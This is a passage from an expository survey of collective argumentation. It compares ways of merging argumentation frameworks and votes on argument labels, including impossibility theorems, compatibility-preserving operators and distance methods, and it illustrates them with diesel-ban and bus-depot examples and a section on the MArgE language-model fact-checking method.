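One entry in the comparison looks wrong. Delobelle and colleagues say that leximax satisfies positive responsiveness, which requires an accepted attack to stay accepted as long as it loses no supporters. Suppose two members report two attacks, x and y, and a third reports only y. Leximax returns both attacks. If the third member then drops y, leximax returns two frameworks, one with only x and one with only y. So x is no longer in every result, although it has lost no supporters.

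Leximax can also be less decisive than the sum. *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks* (Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic, 2019), an extended version of the study, gives a three-member example in which the sum returns one framework, with a total distance of 5, while leximax returns four, each at distances 3, 2 and 1.

The 2015 study also proposes operators that record how many members support each attack. The simplest includes every reported attack, finds the extensions and compares the support for their attacks on one another. In the diesel debate, the extensions are {B, F} and {A, C, E, G}. The attacks from the first set on the second have 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 9 votes, and those in the other direction have 3 + 1 = 4, so {B, F} wins and the ban fails. If the panel compares only the best-supported attack on each side, the two sets tie at 3. The simplest operator can fail to produce an extension,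 so a second version deletes the least supported attacks until a non-empty extension appears.

### Merging the extensions instead

Delobelle and colleagues conclude that the operators have shortcomings and that some of the axioms are too strong. In their example against the axioms, three members all think that b attacks a. Each also reports an attack on b that the other two deny, and each of these attacks comes from a different argument. All three therefore reject b and accept a. Nothing attacks b in the majority graph, so the group accepts b and rejects a. Delobelle and colleagues defend this result, arguing that each attack on b looks like one member's mistake.

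*Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, by Delobelle, Haret and colleagues, uses a five-member example of the same kind to illustrate the opposite priority. All five members have the same extension, so the paper's operators return it. Delobelle and Konieczny worked on both studies, which treat the two priorities as separate projects with separate axioms. The survey *Collective argumentation* found very little discussion of which priority is more rational or fair. The answer plausibly depends on what the members disagree about. If an attack is a factual claim, it deserves suspicion when only one member reports it. If it reflects a ranking of values, there may be no mistake to correct, and it's harder to see why the group should overturn a conclusion that everyone shares.

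Extension-based merging first chooses the set of arguments with the lowest total distance to the members' extensions. The distance between two sets is the number of arguments that belong to only one of them. On the diesel panel, the chosen set is {A, B, F}, with distances of 1, 0 and 5 to the three experts' extensions. The operator then selects the frameworks closest to the members' frameworks among those that have this set as their extension. The result here is Expert 2's graph and a ban, whereas summing distances between attacks yields Expert 1's graph and no ban from the same three submissions.

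The city may object that it cannot accept both the ban and the complaint against it. Operators of this kind take an integrity constraint, a formula that every selected set must satisfy. If the constraint rules out accepting A and B together, {B, F} and {A, F} tie with a total of 7, and the panel is again divided over the ban.

Delobelle and colleagues adapt nine postulates, M0 to M8, from the theory of merging logical belief bases:

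- M0 and M1: the result satisfies the constraint, and it is non-empty if any set can satisfy the constraint.
- M2: if some extensions are common to all members and satisfy the constraint, the result consists of exactly those.
- M3: neither the order of the members nor the wording of the constraint matters.
- M4, fairness: when two members merge and all their extensions satisfy the constraint, the result cannot include an extension of one without including an extension of the other.
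- M5 and M6: if two groups have some results in common, merging them into one group gives exactly those results.
- M7 and M8: if the panel tightens the constraint and some of the old results still satisfy it, those become the new results.

Their main theorem shows that an operator satisfies all nine exactly when each profile has a suitable plausibility ranking of all candidate sets, ties allowed, and the operator returns the highest-ranked sets that satisfy the constraint. Extensions common to every member must share the top of the ranking. In the ranking for two members, each extension of one must have an extension of the other that ranks at least as high. If two groups both rank one set at least as high as another, the combined group must do the same, and it must rank that set strictly higher if either group does. Ranking sets by the sum or the leximax of their distances meets these conditions.

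The guarantees are almost the reverse of those for merging attacks.

| What members agree on | Merging attacks, sum | Merging attacks, leximax | Merging extensions, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report an attack | kept | kept | may disappear |
| Most report an attack | kept | may disappear | may disappear |
| All share an extension | may disappear | may disappear | kept |
| Most have an argument in every extension | may disappear | may disappear | kept |

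Extension-based operators may return several frameworks. Delobelle and colleagues prove that no operator that always returns a single framework satisfies M0 to M8 under the grounded, complete, preferred or stable semantics.

Experts 1 and 2 show why. Their extensions are {B, F} and {A, B, F}. Suppose the constraint requires B and F and excludes C, E and G, so that only the ban remains open. The result must contain at least one of the two sets, and fairness then requires the other. But a preferred extension never contains another preferred extension, the same is true of stable extensions, and the grounded extension is always unique. No single framework can therefore represent the result under any of these three semantics. For the complete semantics, suppose instead that one member accepts only a, the other accepts only b, and the constraint requires exactly one of them. By fairness the result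 is {a} and {b}. A framework with both as complete extensions would also have the empty set as one, because the grounded extension is complete and contained in all the others, but the constraint excludes the empty set.

A panel that insists on a single framework must give up a postulate or limit the constraints it may impose. Delobelle and colleagues leave the search for suitable limits to future work.

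### Merging arguments from several language models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-step method to judge whether a factual claim is true, with language models as the members.

1. Each model writes up to three arguments for or against the claim. At depth 2, it also writes up to three for or against each of those, which produces a tree.
2. The method joins the trees at the claim. It either keeps every argument or combines those with similar meanings, which it detects with a separate text-comparison model.
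3. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The claim itself starts at 0.5 or receives a score from the same model.
4. A fixed formula passes the scores up the tree, and the method declares the claim true if its final score is at least 0.5.

The formula first combines the scores of the arguments on each side, turning two scores x and y into x + y − xy. If the supporters' combined score exceeds the attackers' by d, a claim with base score v rises to v + (1 − v)d. If the attackers' combined score is higher by d, the claim falls to v − vd. For example, supporters at 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.9. With a single attacker at 0.4, d is 0.5, so a claim with base score 0.5 rises to 0.75.

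The method does not search for a closest framework, and usually doesn't need to, because each model generates its own arguments. The trees therefore share little besides the claim and rarely contradict one another about an attack. When there is no such contradiction, Coste-Marquis and colleagues' operators also return the union.

Ng and colleagues tested the method with three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) on three sets of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of inference, and medicine. The two tree-based methods in the table use trees of depth 2 and score the claim with GPT-4o mini.

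| Accuracy | Misconceptions | Inference | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single open model | 71.0% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Separate trees, then a majority vote on the verdicts | 81.1% | 78.5% | 66.9% |
| MArgE | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether to merge arguments or vote on conclusions. Merging was more accurate on all three sets, by 1.9 to 6.4 percentage points. The comparison slightly favours MArgE, because Ng and colleagues report whichever of the two ways of joining the trees did better. Much of the accuracy comes from the scorer. When the claim started at 0.5 instead, MArgE reached at most 71.5%, 69.5% and 58.0%, and on medical claims GPT-4o mini did better without the trees.

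Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with debates in which two open models argued opposite sides and GPT-4o mini judged. At depth 1, MArgE beat every debate format in six of nine combinations of models and claims. At depth 2, MArgE fed GPT-4o mini roughly 12,000 to 13,000 tokens per claim, compared with about 500 in the debates, mainly because it scored each argument in a separate prompt.

MArgE merges evidence about facts, not rankings of values. A similar method might help the diesel panel find out whether there really is no money for subsidies, but it cannot represent the disagreement between Experts 2 and 3 over whether fairness to artisans matters more than clean air.

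## Voting argument by argument on what to accept

A panel can also leave rankings and attacks aside and vote directly on the conclusions. Each member labels every argument *in*, *out* or *undecided*, and the group gives each argument its most common label. Rahwan and Tohmé proposed this rule, argument-wise plurality, in 2010, and Awad and colleagues developed the theory. The group gives argument a the label x when

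#{i : Lᵢ(a) = x} > #{i : Lᵢ(a) = y} for each of the other two labels y.

If two labels tie for first place on any argument, the rule returns no result. The diesel panel has no ties.

| | A | B | C | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for *in* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Votes for *out* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Group | in | in | out | out | in | out |

Under plurality voting, the group accepts {A, B, F}, so the ban passes, whereas Borda's rule and majority voting on attacks both rejected it. With plurality, the group also always accepts every argument that all members accept. Among the independent rules for voting on attacks that Chen and Endriss studied, only dictatorships guarantee this.

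People seem to find plurality natural. Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, showed 400 US residents how committees had voted on the arguments around a conclusion. In 64% of responses, participants let the larger side decide rather than declare the committee undecided because a minority disagreed. But the majority verdicts were always consistent with one another, so the experiment did not test what people think when those verdicts conflict.

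### A rejection without a reason

Suppose a council is discussing an old bus depot.

- a: The city should turn the depot into a park.
- b: A park would cost too much.
- b′: The district is poor and deserves the money.
- c: The buses need the site as a turning place.
- c′: Children need somewhere to play more than buses need to turn.

The objections b and c both attack a. Arguments b and b′ attack each other, and so do c and c′. Three members submit these complete labellings.

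| | a | b | b′ | c | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | out | in | out | out | in |
| Member 2 | out | out | in | in | out |
| Member 3 | in | out | in | out | in |
| Plurality | out | out | in | out | in |

The group rejects the park, but it also rejects both objections to it. In a complete labelling, an argument whose attackers are all *out* must be *in*, so the result is not a complete labelling.

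Awad and colleagues, who use the same graph without the story, recognise this as a form of the discursive dilemma. It matches the contract case exactly if "b is out" stands for "there was a valid contract", "c is out" for "the defendant breached it" and "a is in" for "the defendant is liable". Member 3 then votes like Judge 1, Member 2 like Judge 2 and Member 1 like Judge 3. The definition of a complete labelling takes the place of the legal doctrine, because it makes argument a acceptable exactly when both objections fail.

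### Four impossibility theorems

Awad and colleagues prove four theorems showing that the trouble goes beyond plurality. The theorems use some axioms that the earlier methods did not need:

- Supportiveness: the group gives an argument a label only if at least one member did.
- Weak systematicity: the rule satisfies both independence and neutrality between arguments.
- Strong systematicity: the group also treats the three labels alike. If everyone swaps *in* and *out* in their votes on an argument, for example, the group's verdict swaps too.
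- No-tie universal domain: the rule gives a result for every profile of complete labellings in which no argument has a tie for first place.

Plurality satisfies all four, along with anonymity and monotonicity. It fails full universal domain because of ties, and it fails collective rationality because of cases like the depot example.

For each row of the table, there is a framework on which no rule can satisfy all the axioms listed.

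| Theorem | Number of members | Profiles the rule must handle | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | divisible by three | all | anonymity, strong systematicity |
| 2 | even | all | anonymity, strong systematicity, collective rationality |
| 3 | even | all | anonymity, weak systematicity, collective rationality, unanimity |
| 4 | divisible by three | those without ties | anonymity, weak systematicity, collective rationality, supportiveness |

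Theorem 1 needs only an argument that can take any of the three labels, such as A in the original diesel framework. Let a third of the members vote for each label. Now suppose everyone who said *in* switches to *out*, everyone who said *out* switches to *undecided*, and everyone who said *undecided* switches to *in*. Strong systematicity requires the group's label to change in the same way. But each label still has a third of the votes, so anonymity requires it to stay the same.

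Theorem 2 applies the same idea to an argument that can be only *out* or *undecided*, with half the panel choosing each label. Neither label can win, and collective rationality excludes *in*. Supportiveness also excludes *in*, so the theorem still holds if that axiom replaces collective rationality.

Strong systematicity is a demanding condition, since many people would regard *undecided* as midway between the other two labels. If the panel drops this condition, it could use plurality and mark every tied argument *undecided*. This rule handles all profiles and satisfies anonymity and weak systematicity, but it still rejects the park for no reason. Theorem 3 shows that no other rule with these properties can satisfy both collective rationality and unanimity when the panel has an even number of members.

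The proof uses three arguments. Arguments x and y attack each other, and both attack z. One complete labelling accepts x and rejects y and z, and another accepts y and rejects x and z.

1. Let half the panel submit the labelling that accepts x and half the one that accepts y. By universal domain, the rule returns a result.
2. Everyone rejects z. If everyone had submitted the same labelling, unanimity would have made z *out*. The votes on z would have been the same as they are now, so by independence, which is part of weak systematicity, z is *out* here too.
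3. Let the two halves exchange labellings. Each member now gives y the label that she gave x before. By weak systematicity, the group's new label for y is its old label for x.
4. The exchange changes only who submitted what, so by anonymity the group's labelling stays the same. Hence x and y have the same label.
5. Since z is *out*, collective rationality requires x or y to be *in*. They have the same label, so both are *in*. But they attack each other, which is a contradiction.

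This proof relies on a tie between x and y. Theorem 4 avoids ties by using the depot example, where a, b and c each get one vote for *in* and two for *out*. Anonymity and weak systematicity therefore require all three to get the same label. They cannot all be *in*, because b attacks a. They cannot all be *out* either, because a can be *out* only if one of its attackers is *in*. The only label left is *undecided*, which supportiveness forbids because nobody voted for it.

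The same problem can arise on any panel of three or more members, whether or not its size is divisible by three. Suppose a panel has n members and the park faces n − 1 objections, each in mutual attack with its own rival. Every member but one accepts a different objection, and the last member accepts the park. The park and each objection then get one vote for *in* and n − 1 for *out*.

Supportiveness looks like the easiest axiom in Theorem 4 to give up. If half the members say *in* and half say *out*, *undecided* may be a reasonable compromise, and Awad and colleagues define a weaker version of the axiom that allows it. In the depot debate, however, this compromise would leave all five arguments undecided, so the council would learn nothing from the vote. Another option is to give up independence and repair an illegal result after the vote, as Richard Booth describes in a talk abstract in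 *Arg-LPNMR 2016 Proceedings* (Gaggl, Nieves and Strass, 2016).

### Which parts of collective rationality survive

A complete labelling must meet five requirements. Awad and colleagues check which of these requirements the plurality rule preserves when all members submit labellings of a given kind.

| Requirement on the group's labelling | Grounded | Stable | Semi-stable, preferred or complete |
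|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted argument has no accepted attacker | kept | kept | kept |
| An accepted argument has no undecided attacker | kept | kept | may fail |
| A rejected argument has an accepted attacker | kept | may fail | may fail |
| An undecided argument has no accepted attacker | kept | kept | may fail |
| An undecided argument has an undecided attacker | kept | kept | may fail |

The grounded column is trivial because a framework has only one grounded labelling, which everyone must submit. Stable labellings leave no argument undecided, so the three requirements about undecided arguments hold automatically. In the depot debate, all three labellings are stable, yet the group still rejects an argument without accepting any of its attackers.

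More surprisingly, plurality never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other. Suppose b attacks a and the group accepts both. Then

votes for a *in* ≤ votes for b *out* < votes for b *in* ≤ votes for a *out* < votes for a *in*,

which is impossible. The two ≤ signs hold because anyone who accepts one of the arguments rejects the other. The two < signs hold because *in* wins on both arguments.

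Undecided votes can cause the other failures. Suppose a and b both attack c, and a group of seven votes on all three arguments. Three members accept c and reject both attackers. Two accept a and therefore reject c, and are undecided about b. The last two reject a and are undecided about b and c. The group accepts c, with three votes to accept, two to reject and two undecided. But it is undecided about b, with four votes undecided and three to reject, so an accepted argument has an undecided attacker.

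A majority vote among just three members can leave an argument undecided even when none of its attackers is undecided. In one example, the attackers of c are a and b. The first member is undecided about a and c and rejects b, the second is undecided about b and c and rejects a, and the third accepts c and rejects both attackers. By two votes to one in each case, the group rejects a and b and is undecided about c.

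Changing the number of votes needed does not solve the problem. Chen and Endriss, in *Aggregating Alternative Extensions of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, let each member submit an extension and accept an argument if at least q of the n members include it. They express each requirement on an extension as clauses, each a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. A result by Grandi and Endriss gives the quotas that preserve a clause. If the clause lists k₁ arguments that could be in the extension and k₂ that could be outside it, the quota preserves it exactly when

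q(k₂ − k₁) > n(k₂ − 1) − k₁.

For an attack between two arguments, the clause requires at least one of them to be outside the extension. Here k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 2, so the condition becomes q > n/2. For defence, the clause requires either that the attacked argument is outside the extension or that at least one of the k arguments attacking its attacker is inside. Here k₁ = k and k₂ = 1, so the condition becomes q(k − 1) < k. If k is 1, any quota works, but if k is 2 or more, only q = 1 works.

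Avoiding conflict therefore requires a high quota, while guaranteeing defence requires the lowest one. The formula alone does not prove that no quota can do both, because an extension has to satisfy many clauses at once, but an example proves it. Suppose d and e attack each other, both attack b, and b attacks a. With a quota of one, if one member submits {a, d} and another submits {a, e}, the group accepts both d and e, which conflict. With a higher quota q, suppose one member submits {a, d}, q − 1 members submit {a, e} and the rest submit the empty set. The group then accepts only a, which is not defended against b. All these submissions are admissible, so no quota preserves admissibility on every framework.

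### Graphs on which plurality is safe

Awad and colleagues identify two kinds of graph on which plurality, when there are no ties, always returns a complete labelling.

Voting argument by argument gives results that are consistent with one another when each connected part of the graph is a single issue. Two arguments belong to the same issue if they have the same label in every complete labelling, or if one is always *in* when the other is *out* and vice versa. In the latter case they are also undecided together. The votes on any one argument therefore determine the votes on all the others in its part.

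The other kind limits the attackers, allowing each argument at most one that some complete labelling leaves undecided. An argument that is *in* under one complete labelling and *out* under another is undecided under a third, so all the other attackers have the same status under every complete labelling, and every member agrees on it.

Neither condition implies the other, and the depot graph fails both. The park has two attackers that can be undecided, and the graph consists of three connected issues, {b, b′}, {c, c′} and {a}. Either of two small changes would fix this. If c no longer attacked c′, then c′ would always be *in* and c always *out*, leaving b as the only open objection. If c no longer attacked a, the graph would split into the issues {a, b, b′} and {c, c′}. But real debates often include two objections that people can dispute separately, so these conditions exclude many of them.

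The original diesel graph satisfies both conditions. Each of its six arguments has exactly one attacker, and across its three complete labellings the label of any one argument fixes the labels of the other five, so the six form a single issue. The panel also meets a set of conditions by Bodanza that the survey *Collective argumentation* reports: the panel has an odd number of members, the framework has only three labellings, and each member leaves as little undecided as possible.

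### One shared graph or one graph for each audience

Yet on this apparently safe graph, plurality returned {A, B, F}, which is not conflict-free because B attacks A. Conflict-freeness is the one requirement that plurality is supposed to always satisfy.

This happens because Expert 2 labelled her own defeat graph, in which B's attack on A fails, instead of the original graph. The proof that plurality avoids conflict therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that anyone who accepts an argument rejects everything it attacks. Awad and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and contrast their work with that of Tohmé and colleagues, in which one person may see an attack between two arguments and another may accept both.

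Disagreement arises differently in the two settings. When everyone labels the same graph, members can disagree only if the graph has cycles, because an acyclic graph has only one complete labelling. Under Bench-Capon's condition on cycles, each strict audience has only one complete labelling of its own graph, and audiences disagree because their graphs differ.

The literature on audiences does not fill the gap either. Lisowski and colleagues seek agreement on the attacks and the values behind them, not directly on which arguments to accept. A panel of audiences that votes on labels therefore has to decide what counts as a legal result. It seems the panel could require the result to be legal in the original graph, in some member's defeat graph, or in the defeat graph of a collective ordering. These three standards come from working through the example, not from a published theorem.

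Requiring the group's result to be legal in the original graph is too strict, because the members' own labellings don't have to be. The diesel framework allows audiences seven labellings, and only those that accept {B, F} or {A, C, E, G} are legal in the original graph. Even if all three members shared Expert 2's ranking and submitted {A, B, F}, the panel could not accept it.

If the result has to be legal in at least one member's defeat graph, {A, B, F} passes because it is Expert 2's labelling. This requirement ensures that at least one member can defend the whole result. But each member's graph has only one complete labelling, so the group would always have to adopt one member's labelling in full, which can exclude sensible compromises.

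| Ranking | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|
| EV ≻ ER ≻ SF ≻ IE | {A, B, F} |
| IE ≻ EV ≻ SF ≻ ER | {B, E, F} |
| IE ≻ SF ≻ EV ≻ ER | {A, C, E, F} |
| Plurality | {A, B, E, F} |

No member submitted {A, B, E, F}, but the result is coherent because someone who ranks IE ≻ EV ≻ ER ≻ SF would accept exactly these arguments.

Under the remaining standard, the result must be legal in the graph of a collective ordering, but the panel has to specify which ordering. If it chooses the Borda ordering, the only legal result on the original panel is {B, F}, so the vote on labels is pointless. The vote matters only if any ordering will do. Sadowski and Chudziak's weaker test for defeat graphs works in the same way, since it requires only that some ordering reproduce the conclusions.

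By this looser standard, {A, B, F} is legal. The group accepts both A and B, which requires an ordering that ranks the environment above fairness, but two of the three experts rank them the other way round. The city could give a consistent explanation for the ban, but most of its experts would disagree with it.

In the diesel debate, an odd panel of strict audiences always gets a result that some ordering produces. A labelling without undecided arguments fits an ordering exactly when it meets these conditions:

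- exactly one of B and C is *in*;
- exactly one of F and G is *in*;
- at least one of A and B is *in*;
- at least one of F and C is *in*;
- at least one of F and E is *in*.

Each condition concerns only two arguments, so the vote could break one only if majorities backed a verdict on each argument that no single audience can hold together. As in the vote on attacks, the two majorities would share at least one audience, which would have to hold both verdicts, so this cannot happen.

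The depot debate lacks this protection because whether the park is accepted depends on two objections at once. Let a promote the environment, b the economy and c infrastructure, and let b′ and c′ both promote fairness. The following rankings produce the three labellings that led to the unexplained rejection.

| | Ranking | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | EV ≻ SF ≻ IE ≻ ER | {b, c′} |
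| Member 2 | IE ≻ SF ≻ EV ≻ ER | {b′, c} |
| Member 3 | SF ≻ EV ≻ IE ≻ ER | {a, b′, c′} |

Plurality again rejects a, b and c, and no ordering can make this legal. If b and c are both *out*, nothing left can defeat the park, so every audience would have to accept it. The result therefore fails all three standards. A majority vote on each pair of values would give Member 3's ranking, which leads to accepting the park even though the other two members reject it. Neither method gives the council a decision that most members want and that a ranking of values explains.

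For these three audiences, no rule can satisfy anonymity, weak systematicity, supportiveness and monotonicity and also give a result that fits some ordering. As in Theorem 4, a, b and c must share a label, which cannot be *out* or *undecided*. Without monotonicity, they can all be *in*, since an audience that ranks the environment first can accept the park despite both objections. But then one vote for *in* beats two votes for *out*, so by monotonicity the rule must also accept any argument with two votes for *in* and one for *out*, including b′. The group would therefore accept both b and b′, although they attack each other and one of those attacks succeeds under every strict ranking.

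## Group labellings compatible with every member's view

Even when voting argument by argument gives a consistent result, some members may have to defend a verdict they reject. In *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, Caminada and Pigozzi imagine three European leaders who agree to nationalise a bank if and only if its survival is critical and nationalising it would be legal. Two think its survival is not critical, while the third thinks both conditions hold. The majority verdict against nationalisation is consistent, but the third leader would have to justify it in public while believing the opposite. Caminada and Pigozzi therefore look for group labellings that every member can defend without arguing against their own beliefs.

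### The sceptical, credulous and super-credulous operators

A labelling L₁ is less or equally committed than L₂, written L₁ ⊑ L₂, if every argument that is *in* or *out* under L₁ has the same label under L₂. They are compatible, written L₁ ≈ L₂, if no argument is *in* under one and *out* under the other. Compatibility is the weaker relation, because a member who is undecided about an argument is compatible with any verdict on it.

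Caminada and Pigozzi describe their operators as a meeting with a chair, who works in up to three steps.

1. Initial labels. Under the sceptical operator, the group accepts an argument if every member accepts it and rejects it if every member rejects it. Under the credulous and super-credulous operators, one member's verdict is enough, provided that nobody holds the opposite one. All other arguments start as undecided.
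2. Retreat. The chair looks for accepted arguments with an attacker that the group does not reject, and for rejected arguments with no attacker that the group accepts. These verdicts lack a justification, so she changes them to undecided. Each change can remove the justification for another verdict, so she repeats the check until nothing changes. The order in which she works makes no difference to the result.
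3. Completion, for the super-credulous operator only. The chair accepts any undecided argument whose attackers the group has all rejected, and rejects any undecided argument with an accepted attacker. She repeats this until nothing changes.

The retreat leaves an admissible labelling, so the group has a reason for everything it accepts or rejects. A complete labelling also requires a reason for every abstention, which the completion step provides. The sceptical operator does not need that step, because it returns a complete labelling whenever the members submit complete ones.

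The depot debate shows how the operators differ. In it, the argument for the park, a, faces the objections b (cost) and c (the buses), which are met by the replies b′ and c′. We can add an argument d, that the city should sell the site to a supermarket, and have a attack it. Caminada and Pigozzi use this graph to separate the credulous and super-credulous operators. Suppose one council member has looked only into the cost and another only into the buses.

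| | a | b | b′ | c | c′ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | undecided | out | in | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Member 2 | undecided | undecided | undecided | out | in | undecided |
| Sceptical | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Credulous | undecided | out | in | out | in | undecided |
| Super-credulous | in | out | in | out | in | out |

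Under the super-credulous operator, the group approves the park, although neither member did. This happens because each member dismissed a different one of the two objections.

### Why nobody has to contradict herself

The sceptical and credulous operators produce group labellings compatible with every member's view. The initial labels contradict no member's view, and the retreat only turns verdicts into abstentions, which cannot create a contradiction.

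Each verdict added in the completion step keeps the group's labelling compatible with every member's, assuming that all members submit admissible labellings of the same graph. Suppose the labelling is compatible so far, and the chair now accepts an argument x because the group has rejected all its attackers. By compatibility, no member accepts any of those attackers. A member can reject x only if she accepts one of its attackers, so no member rejects x. Suppose instead that the chair rejects x because the group accepts an attacker y. By compatibility, no member rejects y. A member can accept x only if she rejects all its attackers, including y, so no member accepts x.

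One could go further and look for the most committed labelling compatible with everyone, but there may be several. If one council member accepts b, the other accepts b′, and both are undecided about the buses, the group could accept c′ without contradicting anyone. It could equally accept c, reject the park and sell the site. The ballots give no reason to prefer either choice, so Caminada and Pigozzi stop at the super-credulous operator.

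Under all of the operators, a hundred identical labellings have the same effect as one. Under the sceptical operator, a member's labelling has no influence if another member's is less or equally committed, because that other labelling already limits the result at least as much. Under the other two operators, the less committed labelling has no influence.

### The price on the diesel panel

Experts 1 and 3 hold opposite views on all six arguments of the diesel debate, so every initial label is undecided, whatever Expert 2 submits. The completion step adds nothing on the original attack graph, because every argument has an attacker and all the attackers are undecided. All three operators leave every argument undecided, including the ban.

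No other labelling is compatible with the views of all three experts, and adding fifty more experts who support the ban would not change the result. An open verdict is not neutral in practice, because if the panel recommends nothing, the diesel cars stay on the road, which suits Expert 1 but not the two who wanted the ban.

A strict audience is never undecided, so the sceptical and credulous operators always agree on a panel of such audiences. The super-credulous operator can even produce a group labelling that is incompatible with a member's view. Suppose Expert 3 leaves the panel, and the other two submit the labellings derived from their own defeat graphs. Both accept B and F and reject C, E and G, but Expert 1 rejects the ban (A) and Expert 2 accepts it. After the retreat, the ban is undecided. The completion step then rejects it, because the group accepts B and B attacks A in the original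 graph. Expert 2 then has to defend a verdict against a ban she supports. The proof does not apply to her labelling, which accepts both A and B and so is not admissible on the original graph.

Requiring compatibility can also prevent the group from accepting a conclusion that every member accepts. Suppose x and y attack each other, both attack z, and z attacks w. One member accepts x and w, the other accepts y and w, and both reject z. The sceptical operator first rejects z and accepts w. But the group has accepted neither x nor y, so it has no reason to reject z and therefore no reason to accept w. It ends up undecided about all four arguments.

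Caminada and Pigozzi connect this with a debate about "floating conclusions", which people reach by incompatible routes. The philosopher John Horty considers these less secure than conclusions that rest on a common argument. The economist Klaus Nehring holds that a group should respect a unanimous conclusion when its members share a self-interest in the outcome, but may override it when they share responsibility for the decision, as judges do. The members of a city panel on diesel cars seem closer to the judges.

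### Interval methods

The initial labels of the sceptical and credulous operators belong to a larger family, which Booth, Awad and Rahwan define in *Interval Methods for Judgment Aggregation in Argumentation*. The panel first fixes a set Y of pairs (k, l) that count as sufficiently clear victories, where k is the smaller number of votes and l the larger. The only requirement is that Y contain (0, n), a unanimous vote of all n members. For each argument, the group counts the votes for *in* and for *out*, and adopts the label with more votes if the resulting pair is in Y. If the pair is not in Y, or the two numbers are equal, the argument is undecided.

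Here are five choices of Y on a panel of ten, with the votes in the order *in*, *out*, undecided.

| Victory required | 10, 0, 0 | 6, 4, 0 | 4, 3, 3 | 3, 0, 7 | 2, 1, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity (sceptical initial labels) | in | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| No opposition (credulous initial labels) | in | undecided | undecided | in | undecided |
| More than half of all members | in | in | undecided | undecided | undecided |
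| More votes than either other label | in | in | in | undecided | undecided |
| More votes than the opposite label | in | in | in | in | in |

An interval method is compatible with every member's view exactly when every pair in Y has k = 0, which means that a single opponent can block a verdict.

All interval methods satisfy strong independence, meaning that the verdict on an argument depends only on the votes on it, whatever other arguments the debate contains. They can therefore return labellings that are not complete. Booth and colleagues prove that, on a panel of two or more, no method can combine strong independence with anonymity, unanimity (if all ballots are identical, that ballot is the result), isomorphism (renaming the arguments makes no difference) and collective rationality (the result is always a complete labelling).

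Suppose three members judge a framework in which a and b attack each other, c and d attack each other, and all four attack e. The first member accepts a and is undecided about c and d. The second accepts c and is undecided about a and b. The third accepts b and d. Each of a, b, c and d then has one vote for accepted, one for rejected and one for undecided.

When a and b are considered on their own, exchanging their names only changes who submitted which ballot, so they must get the same label. They cannot both be *in* or both be *out* in a complete labelling, so both are undecided. By strong independence, they remain undecided in the full debate, and the same reasoning applies to c and d. With four undecided attackers, e must be undecided too. But all three members reject e, so unanimity and independence require the group to reject it.

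Booth and colleagues respond by giving up strong independence. They apply Caminada and Pigozzi's retreat and completion steps to the result of any interval method. The repaired method always returns a complete labelling and keeps a weaker property called directionality. Under directionality, if no outside argument attacks a part of the debate, the group can settle that part without looking at the rest. An argument's label can therefore depend on votes about its attackers, but not on votes about arguments further down the chain.

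The repair can overrule the larger side. In the original depot vote, the council rejected the park and both objections to it by two votes to one. The retreat makes the park undecided, since no accepted argument attacks it, and the completion step then accepts it despite the majority's vote. The repair can also drop an argument that a majority accepts. In the diesel ban example, a majority accepts A, B and F, but B attacks A in the original graph, so the repair ends with {B, F} and no ban. Booth and colleagues prove that every repaired interval method overrules the larger side in some case, except those that let a single opponent block a verdict.

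Booth mentions another repair in an overview in the volume edited by Gaggl and colleagues. It uses the votes only to settle mutual attacks. If one of two arguments that attack each other has enough support and the other does not, the method deletes the attack on the supported one and then takes the grounded labelling of the resulting graph. On the diesel panel, F has two votes out of three and G has one. Under a majority threshold, the method deletes G's attack on F, and the grounded extension is again {B, F}.

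### Choosing the closest complete labelling

The group can also start from the complete labellings and choose the one that is nearest to the members' ballots. Booth and Podlaszewski, in *Using Distances for Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, adapt four methods of this kind from Miller and Osherson's work on yes-or-no judgments:

- Prototype picks the complete labelling with the smallest total distance to the ballots.
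- Endpoint first applies a simple rule, such as the credulous initial labels, and then picks the complete labelling nearest to the result.
- Full changes the ballots as little as possible until the simple rule gives a complete labelling, and requires the changed ballots to be complete as well.
- Output does the same but allows any changed ballots.

One natural distance between labellings adds 2 for each argument that is *in* under one and *out* under the other, and 1 for each argument that only one of them leaves undecided. Expert 2's labelling, {A, B, F}, and the labelling {A, C, E, G} agree only on A. Each of the other five arguments is *in* under one and *out* under the other, so the distance is 5 × 2 = 10. The original diesel graph has three complete labellings, so Prototype has three candidates.

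| Candidate | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {B, F} | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| {A, C, E, G} | 12 | 10 | 0 | 22 |
| All undecided | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Prototype picks {B, F}, so the panel reaches a decision and the ban fails. But the result is incompatible with two experts' views, since it contradicts Expert 3 on every argument and Expert 2 on the ban.

Counting every argument can count the same disagreement twice. Anyone who accepts b′ in the depot debate must reject b, so two members who differ over one also differ over the other. Booth and Podlaszewski therefore also consider a distance that divides each argument's contribution by the number of arguments in its issue, the group of arguments whose labels always determine one another. The diesel ranking stays the same under this distance, because all six arguments form one issue and every total is divided by six.

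For the depot, the result depends on whether arguments or issues are weighted equally. If every argument counts fully in the original vote, Member 3's labelling is the unique closest, with a total distance of 12, and the council builds the park that two members reject. If every issue counts equally, five labellings tie at 8, including all three members' ballots. Distance-based methods can therefore fail to give a single answer, as well as violate compatibility and independence.

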